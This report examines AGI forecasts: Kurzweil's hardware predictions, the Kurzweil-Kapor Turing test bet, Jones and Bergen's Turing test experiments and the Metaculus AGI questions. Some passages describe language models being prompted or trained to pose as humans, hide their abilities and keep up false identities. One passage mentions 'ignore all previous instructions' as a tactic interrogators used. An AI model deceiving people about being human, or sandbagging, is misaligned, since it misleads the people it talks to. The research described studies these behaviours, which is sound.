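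The date is this stable only if computing power keeps growing as fast as the formula assumes. If it doubles every two years, a factor of 1,000 moves the date by twenty years. Kurzweil argued in the appendix that the economy "snaps back" after a recession to where it would have been without one, and that even the Great Depression was a weak cycle on top of exponential growth. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is less confident. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he describes progress as a few fragile victories that human folly could undo, as it did in many ancient civilizations.

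### What has happened to the price of computing

Kurzweil was already too optimistic about hardware in the 1990s, when he predicted that by 2019 a computer costing about $6,000 would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, compared this with an Apple workstation that cost more than $10,000 and performed 1.1 × 10¹³, and concluded that he was off by a factor of about 1,000. The real gap was probably smaller, because an Apple workstation is an expensive way to buy calculations, but still large.

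The best comparison for the years since 2005 uses Kurzweil's own figures. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calculated that a dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation, or one doubling every sixteen months. His formula had predicted an increase of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, which is about twenty times as much. In 2005 he gave the doubling time as one year and expected it to shorten, but it has since been longer than a year.

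Multiplying the formula's 2005 value by 11,200 gives about 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023. At the same pace, $1,000 would buy 3 or 4 × 10¹⁵ today, which is more than Moravec's estimate for a human brain but less than half of Kurzweil's. The table extends both trends, with yearly spending fixed at $1 trillion.

| Event | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Formula of 2005 | Doubling every 16 months since 2023 |
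|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 buys one human brain | 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2029 |
| A year's computers match all human brains | 10¹⁷ | 2026 | 2033 |
| A million times all human brains | 10²³ | 2042 | 2060 |
| A billion times all human brains | 10²⁶ | 2049 | 2073 |

At the slower pace, the world's computing capacity still matches that of all human brains in the early 2030s, as Kurzweil's main text says, but it reaches a billion times that level almost thirty years late. Spending ten times as much would bring the second date forward by only about four years. Kurzweil nevertheless writes in the new book that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". He keeps the year but now describes the singularity more vaguely, as people merging with AI and extending their minds many millions of times, and no longer defines it by a billion times the capacity of humanity.

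### Three meanings of 2029

Kurzweil made a separate prediction of human-level AI for 2029, and he has connected that year with several events. In his books, he predicts that by 2029 a machine will pass a Turing test, in which judges converse by text with a machine and with humans and try to tell which is which. MIT Libraries (2011) instead summarized his prediction as saying that scientists will have reverse engineered the human brain by 2029. He has also said that by then an AI will be able to do everything any human can do.

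These events could easily happen in different years. A program could hold a perfect conversation without being able to repair a pipe, and while neuroscientists still argued about how memory works. Kurzweil treats the Turing test as a sign of the broader ability. *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions*, from Press and Appearances, reprints his statement that by passing a valid test an AI would achieve human levels of intelligence.

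Kurzweil has a good argument that AI should pass the Turing test late. A machine that could instantly solve any math problem would be easy to identify, so it has to hide some of its abilities to pass for a person. Kurzweil infers that by the time an AI passes, it will be far better than the best humans in most fields. Passing is therefore strong evidence of ability. But a machine that fails may still have all the abilities that matter for science or the economy, so passing is a poor candidate for a necessary sign of AGI.

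By Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain in 2023. That left six years for the software to catch up by 2029, his date for a machine passing the Turing test. Neither the date nor the test is a mark on the computing scale.

### Hardware without software

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, thought it would take much longer. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes his argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. He saw three ways to get the software: understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen considered a detailed understanding unlikely by 2045, because neuroscientists had only begun to understand the brain and their progress would have to speed up enormously.

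Kurzweil agreed that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". In a talk published by Edge, he said that many observers accepted his hardware forecast and that software was the controversial part. He expected to derive the software from the brain. He said that scanners were doubling their resolution every year, databases of scans were growing about as fast, and researchers were turning the data into working models soon after getting it. He concluded that our understanding of the brain was also growing exponentially.

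The last step is weak because twice as many scans of a brain need not mean twice as much understanding. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil never converted this progress into years, so it could be exponential and still come too late. The scale also suggests that hardware was not the only obstacle. By Kurzweil's formula, a government spending $1 billion instead of $1,000 could have bought 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2002, but nobody knew what program it should run.

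Still, events have supported Kurzweil more than Allen. Researchers produced much of the software for today's AI without a detailed map of the brain. They trained large neural networks on a great deal of data, an approach closest to Allen's third route. Cheap hardware made this possible. Kurzweil recalls that Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early one-layer neural network, told him in 1964 that adding layers should overcome its limits. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without testing the idea. Networks with many layers needed more data and computing power than anyone could afford, and they did not become widely successful until the 2010s. By Kurzweil's figures, the amount of computing a dollar buys rose by a factor of 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016.

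So a forecast based on hardware can be accurate even if hardware alone is not enough, provided that someone already has the right idea and is waiting for the price of computing to fall. But the forecast can't be used to identify the right ideas in advance, or to work out how much computing they will need.

### How people have graded his predictions

Admirers often cite Kurzweil's record, which he graded himself, as a reason to trust his dates. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* lists his marks for 108 predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*: 89 entirely correct by the end of 2009, 13 essentially correct because they came true within a few years, three partially correct, two off by ten years and one just wrong. He counted 127 of a longer list of 147 predictions as correct, the source of his well-known 86 percent accuracy figure.

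Stuart Armstrong, who studied AI forecasts at Oxford, was not satisfied with the ratings he found. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, he divided the 1999 book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers graded the statements as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false, though not all of them graded every statement. A second group, which Malo Bourgon recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, graded the statements separately. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported the percentages.

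| Graders | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil's leniency about dates explains only a little of the gap. Counting the 13 predictions that came true late as false lowers his score for 2009 from 94% to 82%. The score also depends on how graders divide the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements, and one grader marked the first false and the second true. Someone who treated it as a single prediction could mark it all false. A commenter who accepted a prediction only if every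 part of it was right put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10 to 20%.

These scores do not reflect difficulty, because volunteers for *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* had to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was. "People will breathe oxygen" would count as true. A pandemic predicted for 2018 would count as false or weakly false, but one predicted for "around 2018" would count as true or weakly true. A forecaster can raise his score by adding obvious statements or the word "around". The rule is reasonable, since nobody can say objectively how surprising a prediction was twenty years ago, but it means that 30% could be an excellent result or a poor one. Armstrong's subjective impression was that it was much better than chance. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very bad at assessing himself.

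Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, later used the 1999 predictions as one of five case studies. The most useful result for choosing a benchmark event may be how much the graders disagreed. They had the exact wording and the year and could check what had happened, yet the share of predictions each judged true ranged from 30% to 94%. A prediction of "AGI by 2029" gives a year but doesn't define AGI, so graders would have to decide for themselves what counts.

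### "2029 at the latest"

Kurzweil has become more confident about when AGI will arrive, but less specific about what event would mark its arrival. He spoke on April 7, 2026, at HumanX, an AI conference in San Francisco. Lee (2026), in *美 미래학자 커즈와일 “인류 영생” 재차 주장*, quotes him as saying that the definition of AGI may be vague, but that AGI will certainly arrive by 2029. Another Korean report of the talk, Cha's *커즈와일 “2032년 이후 노화 사망 사라질 것*, gives the 2029 date but omits the remark about the definition.

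"At the latest" makes the date a deadline, and vagueness about what counts as AGI makes that deadline easy to meet. People who think the first large language models were AGI can say that Kurzweil's prediction came true years ago, while those who apply his own standard, that the machine must do everything any human can do, will have to wait and may still disagree with him in 2030 about whether it does. This doesn't seem to worry Kurzweil, who, according to Lee, is writing a book for publication in 2029 whose title translates as "AGI Is Here!"

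Kurzweil once agreed to let other people decide whether a machine has passed the Turing test, in a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. The bet has written rules for the test, which Kurzweil says make it much harder than other versions.

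## The Kurzweil-Kapor bet on the Turing test

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. They agreed in advance on how the judges would be chosen and what would count as a pass. They had to write most of the rules themselves because Alan Turing, the mathematician who proposed the test, left the details open.

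### What Turing proposed

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before.

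The pass mark therefore depends on how well men do at the original game. If men fool the interrogator in 30% of games, the machine must do so in at least 30% to pass.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast about the machines of around 2000 and not part of the criterion, though many people have since treated fooling 30% of judges as the pass mark.

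Turing did not specify the length of the test, the number of interrogators or how much they should know about machines. He was also inconsistent about whom the machine should imitate, since one passage, read literally, has it pretending to be a woman, while in a later one its rival is a man. In the broadcast *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), he replaced the single interrogator with a jury that would judge many times and would sometimes be talking to a real man.

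### The rules of the wager

*By 2029 no computer* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) records Kapor's prediction that no computer or "machine intelligence" will have passed the Turing test by 2029. If Kapor wins, the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group he co-founded. If Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

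The rules, *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), require a committee of Kurzweil or his delegate, Kapor or his delegate, and a third person with a "middle ground" position. The first two members choose the third, and if they can't agree, Long Now chooses. The committee then picks three judges and three human foils, who compete with the computer to seem human. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation.

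Every participant except the computer must be a human without machine-enhanced intelligence, whether the enhancement comes from an implant or an external computer. This rule bars judges from asking a chatbot for advice during an interview. Taken literally, it might also exclude people who use chatbots every day at work, which was not a concern in 2002. The computer may be any nonbiological system. It may imitate biological neurons but not contain them.

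Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial, and a session has at least three trials. The computer and the foils all try to seem human, and any of them may invent a life story.

After the interviews, the computer has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges label it human.
2. Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median rank of two or more of the foils.

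The second condition can fail even when the first is met. Suppose the foils in one trial are Ann, Ben and Carla, and Carla gives short, stiff answers. Judges 1 and 2 decide that Carla is the machine and label everyone else human. Judge 3 correctly picks the computer. The three judges rank the candidates as follows.

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
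| Ben | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Computer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The computer has fooled two of the three judges, so it meets the first condition. But it fails the trial because it needs to equal or beat two foils, and its median rank of 2 beats only Carla's. If Judge 1 had ranked the computer just above Ben instead of just below him, both would have a median of 2 and the computer would have passed. Foils like Carla are plausible. *Who are you?* cites an earlier two-person version of the test in which interrogators judged the real people to be human in only 66% of games.

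The ranking is normally the harder condition. Suppose that every judge labels exactly one candidate a machine and gives that candidate the lowest rank, 1. If two judges label the computer a machine, its median rank is 1, while every foil's median is at least 2, so it fails the ranking as well. Under this assumption, any computer that passes the ranking also passes the first condition.

### What the rules leave to the committee

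The committee decides on the equipment, the instructions, the checks against cheating and how to break its own deadlocks. It also chooses the judges, and the rules leave open whether they should be AI researchers, psychologists or members of the public. If the rules turn out to be inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent, Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to change them.

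The largest gap may be that the rules define a pass for the computer without fixing how many of the three trials it has to win. This matters even for a perfect imitation. Suppose the judges cannot tell the four candidates apart at all and rank them at random. Without ties, the computer would be among the top two in half of the trials. Ties count in its favor, which raises its chance of meeting the ranking condition to 9/16, or about 56%. If the trials are independent, its chance of passing a session is then:

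| Trials it has to win | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| At least one of three | 92% |
| At least two of three | 59% |
| All three | 18% |

Kurzweil can improve these odds by trying more than once. He may call for a session before 2029 if he raises the money for it, but Long Now doesn't have to run more than two early sessions. With two early sessions and the final one, a perfect imitation that had to win two trials out of three would have about a 93% chance of passing at least once.

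### Kapor's argument and Kurzweil's reply

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, accepted that a machine might get a perfect score on a college entrance exam or win the quiz show Jeopardy, because these depend on recalling facts. But he thought conversation also draws on bodily experience of how things look, smell and feel, and on emotions, which shape what people are able to think. Most of what people learn through experience is tacit and has never been written down, he argued, so a computer that learned from scanned books would never find it. A smart judge could expose the computer by asking about such experiences.

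Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling. He answered that machines would also have bodies, real or virtual, and could learn by talking to people and watching them. He expected researchers to work out how emotions function by studying the brain, the same approach he used to arrive at the date of 2029. The test measures performance, so the machine needs only to reflect on itself as people do, whether or not it is conscious.

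Kurzweil conceded that the machine's different history would make the test harder. Defending an invented past is more difficult than describing a real one, even for a person, so he concluded that a machine would have to exceed human intelligence to pass.

Kurzweil and Kapor agree more than they seem to, since both expect the test to be very hard for a machine that hasn't lived a human life. They disagree about whether text contains enough about human life for a machine to imitate someone who has lived one. This is partly an empirical question, and experiments have since produced some evidence on it.

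### Eugene Goostman in 2014

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human in five-minute conversations, and the organizers had set the pass mark at 30%, based on Turing's forecast. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, so judges could attribute its mistakes and evasions to his age or his English. Joseph Bonneau, a researcher at Princeton, said in Knibbs's *Did someone win $20,000 over a 12-year-old bet a bot could pass* that a program could pass just as easily by posing as someone who speaks only Bengali to judges who speak only English.

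Kurzweil stood to gain from the announcement but rejected it. He posted a transcript of his own to show how poor the program was. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expects a long period of dubious claims that machines have passed. When Long Now asked on Twitter whether the test was rigorous enough to settle the bet, Kapor answered "Not at all". The resolution criteria worked well in this case because both sides could see at once that the test fell far short of them.

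### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Later evidence is much stronger. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran an experiment at the University of California San Diego and released their first results in 2025. They published these results with a longer replication in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026).

Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. They took turns as interrogators and human witnesses and completed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

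The machines were the language models GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B and GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Some of the models got a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also got the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

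| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | | | 59% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | |

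ELIZA and GPT-4o were controls. If the interrogators had paid no attention and guessed, a machine would also have seemed human in half of the games. But they identified the real person in 77% of the games against ELIZA, so most of them were not merely guessing.

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score. Jones and Bergen argue that this does not invalidate the result, because every machine needs some instructions and a model without any would admit to being an AI. They concede that the models could not work out on their own how to seem human.

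The 73% result is odd if the test measures whether a machine is indistinguishable from a person. An interrogator who reversed every choice would have been right 73% of the time against GPT-4.5, so the interrogators noticed some difference and misread it. Jones and Bergen explain that a machine wins by matching people's idea of a human, which real humans don't always do. They suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. The participants got no feedback between rounds, so they could not learn from their mistakes, and the trick might not work on judges who had practiced.

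Asking about human experiences was among the interrogators' least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces that the models can imitate it easily. Kapor seems to have underestimated how much of this knowledge people write down. Typing nonsense or telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions worked better, although few interrogators tried either. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge and reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

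### Follow-ups and the distance to the bet

For the replication, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new Prolific participants and made every conversation last fifteen minutes. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, which is only marginally above chance, but a machine doesn't have to beat humans to pass. Since the model and the time limit both changed, the fall from 73% to 59% doesn't isolate the effect of the extra time. The comparison is fairer for LLaMa, whose score among Prolific participants fell from 65% to 56%, but chance could easily produce that difference with about 150 games in each group.

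Other researchers repeated the test in Finnish, a language in which they expected models to do worse. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges identified the machine correctly in 17 of 36 games, chose wrongly in 16, and were undecided in three. The model met the criterion the researchers had registered in advance. But with so few games, judges who could spot the machine 60% of the time might well have produced the same result.

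None of these tests can settle the bet, because the committee did not run them and the conditions were much easier for the machine. Jones and Bergen's interrogators divided at most fifteen minutes between two witnesses, while each judge in the wager has two hours for every candidate. The median conversation in the replication had 22 messages, which at the same pace would become 176 in two hours. The machine would have to keep its invented life consistent throughout, while being questioned by a judge the committee had chosen. Jones and Bergen recommend tests of an hour or more, with expert interrogators and rewards for good judgment.

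It is hard to predict how much difference these conditions would make. Interrogators who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots did no better than the others, which suggests that casual experience is not enough. But the students did better than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask about the latest slang or lunch spots on campus. The rules do not forbid the committee from choosing judges and foils who share a profession or a hometown.

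### Hiding abilities and learning to deceive

A machine in 2026 can fail the Turing test by showing more knowledge than a person would have. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were especially likely to be right when they picked a witness as the human because that witness didn't know something. This supports Kurzweil's point that a machine has to hide some of its abilities to pass.

Turing anticipated this. One of his sample questions asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer, given after a pause of about thirty seconds, is 105,621, which is 100 too low. He also discussed the objection that the game is unfair to machines, since a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once through slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine might think very differently from a person and lose for that reason. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" but replied that nobody need worry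 about it if a machine can play the game well anyway.

His reply applies only to a machine that passes the test. In an introduction to Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland concludes that passing is arguably a sufficient sign of thinking but not a necessary one. Kapor could therefore win the bet even if a machine with human-level intelligence exists by 2029.

Some critics also deny that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. In 1956 the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy imagined a machine that stores a suitable reply to every possible conversation of a given length and looks up what to write, so that it would pass without thinking. Copeland answers that such a table would be astronomically large, so the example shows only that a mindless machine could pass in some imaginable world, not that one could pass in ours. Jones and Bergen raise the more practical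 doubt that the test measures how human a machine seems, and they suggest that a lack of intelligence is no longer the main obstacle to seeming human.

Passing also takes deception. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reports that Jones called the test a "game about lying for the models". One trader, commenting on the question *AGI When?* on Manifold, a play-money betting site, predicted that nobody would ever train an AI to lie well enough to pass, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules. The trader did not think this made the bet unfair. Kapor had written about how hard it is to imitate a person precisely, and Turing knew that his test demanded more than intelligence. The trader argued that they made the test that hard so that a pass would remove all doubt.

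This is a good defense of the test as proof, but it makes the bet a poor way to date the arrival of AGI. The prediction that nobody will build such a machine also looks too strong. A page of instructions was enough to make GPT-5 keep up a false identity for fifteen minutes, and researchers are already training models to seem more human. *HAL* (2026) used a language model to compare the human and machine conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment and say which seemed human and why. It then sorted the model's 2,735 reasons into 53 groups and used the resulting traits for training. Someone who wanted to win the bet for Kurzweil could do the same with two-hour conversations and a much larger model.

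### The odds

The bet is still open, and forecasters have mostly favored Kurzweil. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), on the forecasting site Metaculus, uses the bet's own test. On October 30, 2025, the 525 forecasters put the chance of a pass at 85%. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil a 60% chance. Metaculus also includes a Turing test in a longer list of conditions for AGI.

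Part of the gap may come from the wording of the Manifold question, which resolves in Kurzweil's favor only if Long Now announces that he has won. Traders therefore also have to consider whether anyone will organize the test and enter a suitable machine. Either man could also concede, and one trader thought Kapor might if he came to believe that machines were clever enough to pass, even though nobody had trained one for the test.

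On October 17, 2025, the median forecast for a similar Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was May 10, 2029, less than eight months before the bet's deadline. The forecasters' range was November 2026 to October 2033. In May 2026, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reported that Kurzweil still expected a machine to pass by 2029 and thought the date might be too cautious.

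## Two Metaculus questions with two lists of tests

Metaculus has run two questions about the arrival of AGI since 2020, and each defines it by a list of four tests. One asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system, and the other asks about the first "general" one. On October 26, 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were September 3, 2027 for the weakly general system and November 8, 2030 for the general one. Someone who quotes "the Metaculus date for AGI" could therefore mean either of two dates more than three years apart.

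### Turning a word into tests

The person who writes a Metaculus question also writes its resolution criteria. Forecasters enter probabilities, which the site combines into a community forecast, and they earn points according to what happens. The points are fair only if people can agree afterwards whether the event took place, so the question writer needs tests whose results others can check.

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* is an early version of the weakly general question. Its author concedes that AGI is hard to define precisely. He chose tests close to established benchmarks and accepted that they arguably set a lower bar than a direct contest between machines and people. Metaculus later changed "Artificial General Intelligence system" in the title to "weakly general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system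 be devised, tested* copies the criteria of the general question for traders on that site.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test like the one for the Loebner silver medal | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas | 90% on average on MMLU |
| Problem solving | 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, at the first attempt |
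| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a model car |

The Loebner Prize was a contest in which judges chatted with programs and people. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. In "The ladder didn't fit in the van because it was too long", "it" means the ladder, but if "long" becomes "short", "it" means the van. The SAT is an American college entrance exam, and the system must have trained on fewer than ten of them. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game about finding keys and avoiding traps. Points are rare, so a program that learns from its score gets little guidance. The system must learn the game from the screen and the standard controls.

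In the general question's Turing test, the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favor the human participants. A robot has to assemble the model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, from instructions written for people. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. APPS is a set of programming problems, and a program counts as a solution only if it passes every check.

Both questions require a single "unified" system, to exclude a bundle of specialized programs. The system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. A company could still meet this requirement by training one language model on each of the four tests in turn. The same network would then do everything, but the result might be closer to a bundle than the author intended.

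The weakly general question describes its tests as easy for a typical college-educated person. That can't be quite right for the SAT, since three quarters of students score below the 75th percentile. The general question requires only that at least some humans can complete each test. Few people, if any, could answer 90% of the questions across all the subjects in MMLU.

The general question has also changed since people began forecasting on it. It used to require an average of 90% on MMLU and at least 75% in every subject. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows that only the average remained by March 2026. A system that scores 92% in 56 subjects and 40% in the last one averages 91%, so it meets the new requirement but would have failed the old one.

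### Demonstration, statement or vote

The general question has three routes to resolution, and whichever comes first settles it:

1. Someone directly demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria.
2. The developers make a confident and credible statement that an existing system can meet them.
3. A panel of three decides by majority vote. The panel consists of the question's author and two AI experts whom he chooses.

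The weakly general question has the same elements, but its panel votes only if people dispute whether a system qualifies. For both questions, the author has one vote and picks the other two voters, which is more influence than Kurzweil or Kapor has over the committee for their bet.

A developer's statement could settle either question without anyone running the tests in public, but only if it addresses the criteria. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. A statement that GPT-6 Astra can explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge would be more useful to Metaculus because it addresses one of the criteria.

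The resolution date is the day the public could first read or hear about the system and its capabilities, even if the judgment comes later. If a panel decided in 2028 that a model announced in 2026 had met the criteria, the question would resolve to 2026. The AI that settles the question may therefore already exist.

### Three passes and a video game

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four weakly general tests as passed, with only the Atari game left. *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. The question requires a single system to pass all four tests, so none of these three meets it.

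The exam results are the least doubtful. Mollick refers to the Winograd Schema Challenge in general, while the question asks for a robust version of it, such as the larger data set Winogrande, but few people now doubt that a leading model would pass either. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, so school mathematics should not be an obstacle. The limit on training data may be, because a model trained on much of the web has very probably seen more than nine SAT exams. A strict judge could disqualify every leading model for this reason, although the rule was meant to prevent memorization, and few people think Astra needs to memorize the SAT to do well on it.

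For the Turing test, Mollick relies on GPT-4.5, which won 73% of its five-minute games in Jones and Bergen's experiment. The Loebner finals were harder. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the format used up to 2018, in which each of four judges questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. This format is much closer to Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, which GPT-5 won 59% of the time, than to the two-hour interviews in Kurzweil's bet. The main difference from Jones and Bergen's games is that Loebner's judges were experts. For this test, AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, not from Astra.

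The 2023 post on the Loebner Prize called this the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weak point can keep probing it. In the discussion *Is weakly general AI already possible*, the same writer called the other tests relatively easy, but joked that a system built for text might fail to qualify only because it couldn't play Montezuma's Revenge. By Mollick's count, AI has since passed every test except Montezuma's Revenge.

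Language models have done badly at the game itself. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o by showing it four successive frames at a time and asking which action to take. GPT-4o scored 0. A person scores about 4,750, and a specialized Atari program scored 544 after 25 million steps of training, which is more than 100 hours of play even at 60 steps per second. GPT-4o correctly worked out that it should fetch the key, but it kept failing to carry out the plan.

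GPT-4o is now old, but the newest evidence about Atari games doesn't cover Montezuma's Revenge. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 games, and paused each game while the model was thinking. The models often misjudged which way an object was moving, and some repeated the same actions regardless of what happened on the screen. Programs trained for a single game came first in 14 of the 16 games that had such a program. Fu and colleagues avoided games with sparse feedback, and chose ones where a person who already knows the rules can work out the controls and scoring from a 30-second clip. This suits a benchmark of short runs, but it rules out a game like Montezuma's Revenge. None of the models tested is as recent as GPT-6 Astra, so the results don't show whether Astra could learn the game.

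whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about an early OpenAI agent that controls a computer, argues that the question has been "resolved in spirit". The blogger had built a simplified platform game that Operator could see more easily. Operator recognized the hazards and used a grappling tool to save time, but then got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see that it was moving up. It finished after the blogger told it to keep pressing the button. The experiment supports the claim that planning is no longer the main difficulty. But the criterion asks a system to learn from the screen and the controls, and these were the parts with which Operator needed help.

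### The general list

Leading language models passed an average of 90% on MMLU in 2024, so the knowledge test is no longer an obstacle. Current models can very probably solve most interview-level programming problems too, but recent APPS scores are hard to find because developers have moved on to newer tests. The coding result AGI Society lists for Astra is 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If more than a tenth of the checks in APPS contain mistakes, correct programs could fail them, and no system could reach 90% without cheating.

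Nobody appears to have run the two-hour Turing test with images and audio, or to have shown a general AI system assembling the Ferrari. An earlier comparison with these criteria, summarized by Longterm Wiki, found AI systems closest to passing on language and reasoning and further behind on robotics and coding. AI systems have become much better at coding since then. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of robot bodies, including a simulated humanoid, an arm and a real four-legged robot. Moving such a body is a useful first step, but assembling a model kit also requires handling small parts precisely over a long series of operations.

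Forecasters seem to expect another test on the list, probably the car, to take about four years longer than the Turing test. In October 2025, the median date for a related question about a long adversarial Turing test was May 2029, while the median for the general question was June 2033.

### Waiting for the last test

A list of tests that a system must all pass is a conjunction, and its date is the latest of the separate dates. If *T*₁ to *T*₄ are the dates on which the system passes each test, the question resolves at

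*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄)

Suppose each of the four tests has a 90% chance of being passed by some year. If the tests are independent, the chance that all four are passed is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. In practice the results are correlated, since a better model is better at most things, so the true chance is probably higher. But it can't exceed the chance for the least likely test. If one test has only a 20% chance because nobody has much reason to run it, the whole list has at most a 20% chance, however good the system is at the other three.

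Each date also depends on when a machine gains the ability and when someone decides to test it. A machine may be able to play Montezuma's Revenge years before anyone asks it to. Developers stop reporting a benchmark once models do well on it, so each new system is less likely to have a score on every item. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5, the model Mollick credited with passing the Turing test, so nobody outside the company can now test it on Montezuma's Revenge.

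Another problem with the Loebner criterion is that the contest no longer exists. The organizers dropped the judges in 2019 and ended the prize after that year. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous". The weakly general question avoids this outcome because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win silver, but someone still has to organize one and persuade others that it is similar enough.

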